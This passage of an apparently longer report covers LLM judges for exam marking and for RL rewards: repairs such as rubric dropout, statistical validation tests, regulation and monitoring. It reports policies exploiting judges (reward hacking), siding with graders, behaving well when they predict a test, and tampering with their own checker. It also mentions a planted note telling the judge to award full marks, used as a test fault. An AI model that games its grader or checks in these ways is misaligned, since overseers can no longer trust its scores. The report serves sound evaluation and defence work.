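| Told that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later versions also sided more with the grader on neutral choices of coding style, on average across 14 tests. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

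This is good evidence that the tendency grew during one large training run. It isn't evidence about rubrics in particular, and the study didn't test the released version of o3. If the tendency is common, replacing a faulty judge won't necessarily make a policy pursue what its developers want. The policy may adapt to the new judge, and it may behave well in a test because it predicts that the test will reward good behaviour.

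### Which repairs help

A stronger judge is the best-supported fix for wrong verdicts, though cost is the main obstacle. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, it greatly reduced undeserved credit and lessened the damage from incomplete rubrics. In GPT-5.4's ratings of the medical answers, made without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 points after training with the weak one.

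Developers who can't afford this can make a weak judge harder to exploit by varying which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI study, removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. Suppose half the criteria are removed and an answer leads its group by 5 points. A lead that comes from one criterion disappears half the time, while a lead that comes from five criteria worth a point each disappears entirely only about 3% of the time. The method therefore gives a steadier reward to answers that are better on several criteria.

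Dropping criteria at random works less well when some of them repeat each other. If three criteria cover much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. *CDRRM* found that deleting criteria at random barely changed a judge's accuracy on fixed comparisons, which suggests that such repetition is common. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

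Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini for rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, for a check every 20 steps. On science questions with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the score Sonnet gave fell 21.5 points from its peak without the method and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The method slowed the decline, but stopping training at the peak would have kept the score much higher. In the medical runs, giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than making no repair.

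The obvious way to repair an incomplete rubric is to add criteria that penalise false claims, padding and irrelevant material, but there is little direct evidence that this works. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common faults, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to anticipate the faults that matter. It may work better to read the policy's answers during training and add criteria for the faults that appear, though the policy may learn to exploit the new criteria too. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs exploitable criteria before training begins and is meant to supplement repairs made during training.

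A judge from another model family is most useful as an occasional check, because the policy isn't training on its errors directly. Yang and colleagues checked periodically with Sonnet and found a decline that didn't show in the training judge's scores. The Meta and Yale experiment shows why one outside judge isn't enough, particularly if the training judge learned from it. Some checks should leave out the rubric, since any judge that follows an incomplete rubric will miss the same faults. People should also read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered that the best marks in their experiment were undeserved.

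Early stopping takes few extra resources and can be combined with any of these repairs, provided that the signal to stop doesn't come from the training judge. It limits the damage but doesn't teach the policy anything more, and it is least useful when hacking starts early. In Wang and colleagues' case with the earliest hacking, a developer would have had to stop training before step 68.

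## Tests to pass before a judge is used

A judge that works well on one exam or training run can do badly on the next, so a school or developer has to test it on the job it will do. The table sets out six steps, and a judge that fails one needs to be fixed before it goes on to the next. Some of the thresholds come from two statistical tests of whether an LLM can replace human markers, described in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The rest are judgement calls, and people with other stakes could reasonably set them differently.

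| Step | Pass condition | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision | Someone has written down a limit for each kind of error before seeing any results | Judgement |
| 2. Build a marked sample | At least 100 pieces from the intended setting, each with two independent human marks, or three for a replacement test | Calderon and colleagues suggest 50–100 pieces, Omar and colleagues about 100 |
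| 3. Compare with baselines | The judge passes a replacement test and beats a constant mark | Published margins, which a school may want to tighten |
| 4. Break down the errors | No score level or student group exceeds the limits from step 1 | Judgement |
| 5. Alter the work | Harmless changes alter no more verdicts than a rerun does, and the judge catches planted faults | Judgement |
| 6. Run beside humans | Results on live work match the sample for one full marking cycle | Judgement |

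### The cost of each error

Suppose two judges each mark 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 5% | 15% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 10% |
| Correct answers failed | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers passed | 120 | 40 |
| Total errors | 150 | 130 |
| Cost, if failing a correct answer is four times as bad | 240 | 400 |

The strict judge makes fewer errors, but the lenient one does less harm if wrongly failing someone is more than 1.33 times as bad as wrongly passing them. No experiment can determine this ratio. A school awarding a qualification might set it well above one, while a school deciding who needs extra help might set it below one, because a pupil who wrongly passes goes without the help.

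For marks on a scale, schools could set limits on the average error, the share of scripts with an error above a set size, and wrong pass/fail decisions. They should also decide in advance what happens when the judge returns no readable verdict. Sending the script to a person is safer than recording a zero.

### How much work people need to mark

The sample used to test the judge should come from the same course, question type and kind of student as the work it will mark. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, Williamson (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and calls for evidence specific to each qualification. The human markers should work without seeing the judge's marks or each other's. Part of the sample should stay unused until the prompt is final, because a prompt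 chosen for its results on certain scripts will look better on those scripts than on new ones.

A small sample can make a judge look safer than it is. If a judge accepts none of n wrong answers, the 95% upper limit on its false acceptance rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a judge rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wrong answers it would pass is about 1%. If the test has only 30 wrong answers and the judge rejects them all, the limit is 9.5%, so it could still pass nearly one wrong answer in ten.

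The number of wrong answers is what counts here. If one answer in ten is wrong, a random sample needs about 3,000 answers to include 300 wrong ones. People can save time by collecting extra wrong answers, but they shouldn't take them from work a judge has already rejected, because those are the mistakes judges catch easily.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose the 300 wrong answers come from ten questions, 30 from each, and errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 answers then carry as much information as about 77 independent ones (300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1)), and the upper limit rises to 3.8%. A sample that covers many questions is therefore more informative than an equally large one that covers a few.

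### Comparing the judge with another marker

The judge should first agree with human markers more closely than a program that gives every script the same mark does. For essays, a formula that predicts the mark from the word count is also a useful comparison. If the judge does no better than the formula, its agreement with people is poor evidence that it can assess the writing.

The comparison with people needs more care. With two human marks per script, a school can use the third-grader test from the KAUST exams. With three or more, it can use the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues, which works as follows:

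1. Set one marker aside.
2. On each script, measure how far the judge's mark is from the remaining markers' marks, and do the same for the absent marker's mark.
3. Calculate ρ_J, the share of scripts on which the judge is at least as close, and ρ_H, the share on which the absent marker is at least as close. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_J > ρ_H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
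5. Repeat for each marker, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the markers.

Suppose that on 100 scripts the judge is closer on 25, the absent marker is closer on 30, and they tie on 45. Then ρ_J is 0.70 and ρ_H is 0.75. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins this comparison (p ≈ 0.02). It passes the whole test if it also wins the comparisons with the other two markers. With the same proportions on 50 scripts, p is about 0.08 and the judge fails.

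The judge in this example passes even though the human was closer more often. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the judge gets the most leeway where human labour costs the most. That is reasonable for labelling research data but hard to defend for exam marks, because the school saves money by accepting errors in its students' marks. A smaller ε is fairer to students, but it requires more scripts and makes the test much harder to pass. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, all since overtaken, every model failed on nine of ten datasets when ε was below 0.05.

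A judge can also pass on some criteria and fail on others. In a task rating images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. If a rubric has several criteria and students see a mark for each, the judge should pass on each one.

In large exams, the same three people rarely mark every script. The test in Omar and colleagues doesn't require them to, but it does need three human marks for every script. It repeatedly draws a random sample of scripts, picks three human marks for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's mark. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. By default, the judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, human disagreement is 0.40,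 so the fall must be less than 0.04.

In simulations, a judge that was more accurate than the humans passed this test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. On real data, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompting method, the number rose to 95, but this is inflated because trying up to five methods on the same items gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On one image dataset, where the correct answers were known, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as a human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

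The test stops being meaningful when human markers barely agree, because its margin widens as they disagree more. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Neither replacement test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the human markers.

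### Score levels, student groups and altered work

Random error in the human marks can make compression look worse than it is. The school can avoid this problem by having two people mark each script independently, sorting the scripts by the first marker's marks, and measuring the judge's error against the second marker's. If the judge still overmarks the weakest scripts, the compression is real.

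Checking whether a judge treats groups of students equally takes large samples. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks and each of two groups has 30 scripts, the uncertainty in the difference between their average errors is about ±1.5 marks. Finding no significant difference is then only weak evidence that the judge is fair. An 80% chance of detecting a one-mark difference takes about 140 scripts per group. Schools with small groups may have to pool results over several years and have people review more of those students' work in the meantime. They should also compare wrong decisions at the pass mark, since two groups with the same average error can have different proportions of students who wrongly fail.

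The next step is to test the judge on altered copies of the work, which tools such as the RAND harness can generate. The judge's verdict on each copy should be compared with its verdict on the original. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the school also needs to rerun the judge on unaltered copies. If 6 of 200 verdicts change in the reruns and 20 change with a new layout, the layout probably affects the verdicts.

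Planted faults test whether the judge lowers the mark by roughly the amount the mark scheme prescribes. The faults can include a missing step, a wrong final digit, a blank page, an answer to a different question, or a note telling the judge to award full marks. A judge that will supply rewards should face a stricter test, which it fails if it reliably accepts even one kind of bad answer, however rare that kind is in the test set.

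In the last step, the judge marks live work, but only the human marks count. This can expose problems missing from a tidy sample, such as crossed-out answers, poor scans and replies that the code can't parse. If the error rate falls outside the range predicted from the sample, the school should find out why before using the judge's marks.

### Correcting a pass rate

A school or developer may only want to know what share of the work is good enough. If the judge's error rates are known, the true share is

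true pass rate = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

where a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it has the same form as the correction for noisy rewards. If the lenient judge passes 70% of a new year group, the estimate is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 62%.

The result depends heavily on how well a and r are known. If the 30% comes from 50 wrong answers, 15 of which the judge accepted, the 95% range for a is about 19% to 44%. The corrected pass rate could then be from 51% to 67%, before allowing for uncertainty in r.

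Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer a method for small human samples, called constrained maximum likelihood. It combines a few pieces that both people and the judge have labelled with many that only the judge has labelled. They use it to estimate how often a model fails, but the equations work equally well for a pass rate, θ. With t = 1 − r, the method looks for the θ, t and a that maximise

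n₁₁ log(θt) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − t)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)a) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − a)) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

where p = a + (t − a)θ is the chance that the judge passes a piece. In each n, the first subscript is the human verdict and the second is the judge's, with 1 for a pass. N₁ and N₀ count the judge's passes and fails on the pieces without human labels.

The constraint keeps t and a within ranges calculated from the human sample. By default, these are 75% credible intervals, calculated by treating every rate as equally likely before seeing the data. If the judge accepted 6 of 20 wrong answers, a must lie between about 0.21 and 0.43. These limits prevent an implausible error-rate estimate when there are few human labels, and the ranges narrow as labels are added.

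On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, roughly what a tenth more human labels would achieve. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for different levels of its confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. The method handles only yes/no verdicts, and it introduces a bias if the ranges miss the true error rates. Either correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the human-labelled sample and the rest of the work.

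Neither correction identifies which students have the wrong result. Of every 1,000 students in the example, the judge passes 700, about 115 of whom should have failed. It fails the other 300, about 31 of whom should have passed. The correction shows that the judge passes about 85 students too many, but failing 85 of the 700 at random would mostly fail students who deserved to pass. A corrected average is useful for comparing years or models, but someone has to look at a student's work to correct that student's result.

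### What regulators require

In England, a judge that passed every test above still couldn't be the sole marker of a GCSE or A level. Ofqual, the exam regulator, told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI in this way does not comply with its rules (Ofqual, 2024). According to its policy paper, marking decisions require human judgement, and bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the rule, under which an assessor is a person who marks work or reviews the marking, and says the rule also applies when a school or college marks the assessment itself.

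The regulator's position has not changed since. In January, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026, and a notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* says the regulatory approach "remains the same". An exam board can therefore use a judge to find human marks that need a second look. These rules cover regulated qualifications, not ordinary homework.

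Williamson points out that agreement with human marks alone can't establish validity, and that the more the AI affects the final result, the stronger the evidence should be. The paper doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough. This matters because a person who approves hundreds of machine marks an hour is formally involved but has little chance of catching an error.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, except for some that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Schools that use these systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the supplier must justify one. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied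 these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so schools and suppliers should check the amended text for the date in force.

### Review, appeals and monitoring after launch

Human review works best when the reviewer marks the script before seeing the judge's mark, because a reviewer who sees that mark first may just confirm it. The review should include scripts near a grade boundary, scripts on which runs or models disagree, and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the review could miss a script that deserves 12 out of 40 but receives 30 on every run, since its mark is consistent and far from the boundary.

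A student who appeals should get a fresh mark from a person. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, argued that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, and warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). Schools can make appeals easier by keeping the script, the rubric, the prompt, the model version and the judge's full reply. But appeals can't replace monitoring, because few students will challenge a mark that is too high.

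After any change to the model, prompt, rubric or extraction code, anchor essays can show whether the average has shifted, but the school needs to repeat steps 3 to 5 to check whether the errors now affect different students. It also has to keep people who can do this work, and may eventually have none if it stops marking by hand. Williamson lists this loss of marking expertise among the risks of AI marking, along with students and teachers learning to game the system.

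A routine check can easily miss a scoring fault, as happened with the 2025 Massachusetts state tests, known as MCAS. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, the state's education department confirmed wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 school districts. The department blamed a temporary technical issue with AI grading, and the essays were rescored. The scoring engine may not have been an LLM, but the same could happen with an LLM judge.

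The fault affected about 0.19% of the essays. A random check of 300 essays would have had a 57% chance of finding none of the affected ones, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would have required checking about 1,600. But a temporary fault probably affects some batches much more than others. If all 1,400 errors had fallen in one batch of 5,000, checking 20 essays from that batch would almost certainly have exposed the problem. It therefore makes sense to check a few essays from every batch and watch for sudden changes in each batch's average mark or number of zeros.

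### Extra tests for a judge that supplies rewards

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough guide to how well it will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi's review cites a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But another checker, though far more accurate than a widely used rule-based one, raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points more than the rule-based one did. A checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that had beaten it on a standard benchmark.

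Under one reporting protocol, developers measure false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. These error rates can change a lot during a run. In one run that used the policy's own majority answer as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Under the protocol, developers should also identify the evaluation judge separately from the one that supplies the rewards, and report a trusted reward beside the training reward. Where possible, the trusted reward should come from something other than a language model, such as tests or an answer key. Developers should also test the judge with attacks, and report results for both the final and the best checkpoint and the number of replies with no valid verdict.

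Developers should also repeat each run several times. If half of all runs collapse, as in one maths experiment, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will all avoid collapse. Developers should check results for individual problems too. In one study, three models taken together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems after training and gained it for only 0.7%, although the usual accuracy score stayed flat or rose.

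People should also read some of the answers, since an AI detector that compared ten records of coding agents at a time still did poorly on subtler forms of cheating. One useful audit is to take 200 accepted answers at random from each checkpoint and count how many are wrong. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the share of wrong answers should fall as the policy improves. For a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers and every correct one, it falls from about 10% to 3% as the policy's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%. A rise from 10 wrong answers in 200 to 30 is a clear warning. The audit should also cover rejected answers, since the false rejection rate can't be calculated without them.

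The protocol doesn't set stopping rules, so the following ones are judgements:

- Stop if the trusted reward falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises.
- Stop if the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones clearly exceeds its starting level.
- Stop if one phrase or layout spreads through the accepted answers without making them better.
- Keep the checkpoint with the best trusted reward, even if the training judge prefers a later one.

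The checks should continue for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that tried to tamper with their own checker, failed, went back to solving the task, and later succeeded at tampering. In the maths experiment where half the runs collapsed, most collapses were locked in within about 170 steps, so a check every 200 steps would often have come too late.

### Why one judge may not suit both uses

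The lenient judge from the first step may be the better choice for a school, but the strict one is usually better for training. The strict judge's J is 0.75, against 0.65 for the lenient one, and it accepts a third as many wrong answers. This assumes that neither judge makes errors that the policy can exploit. A phrase that always earns a pass could ruin a training run, but a class of 30 pupils might never write it.

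A judge can also be good enough for training but unacceptable for an exam. A policy can usually learn from a judge that rejects a tenth of correct answers at random, marks down a particular format or takes two marks off every answer. In an exam, each of these errors deprives pupils of marks they have earned, and they have no later attempt in which to adapt.
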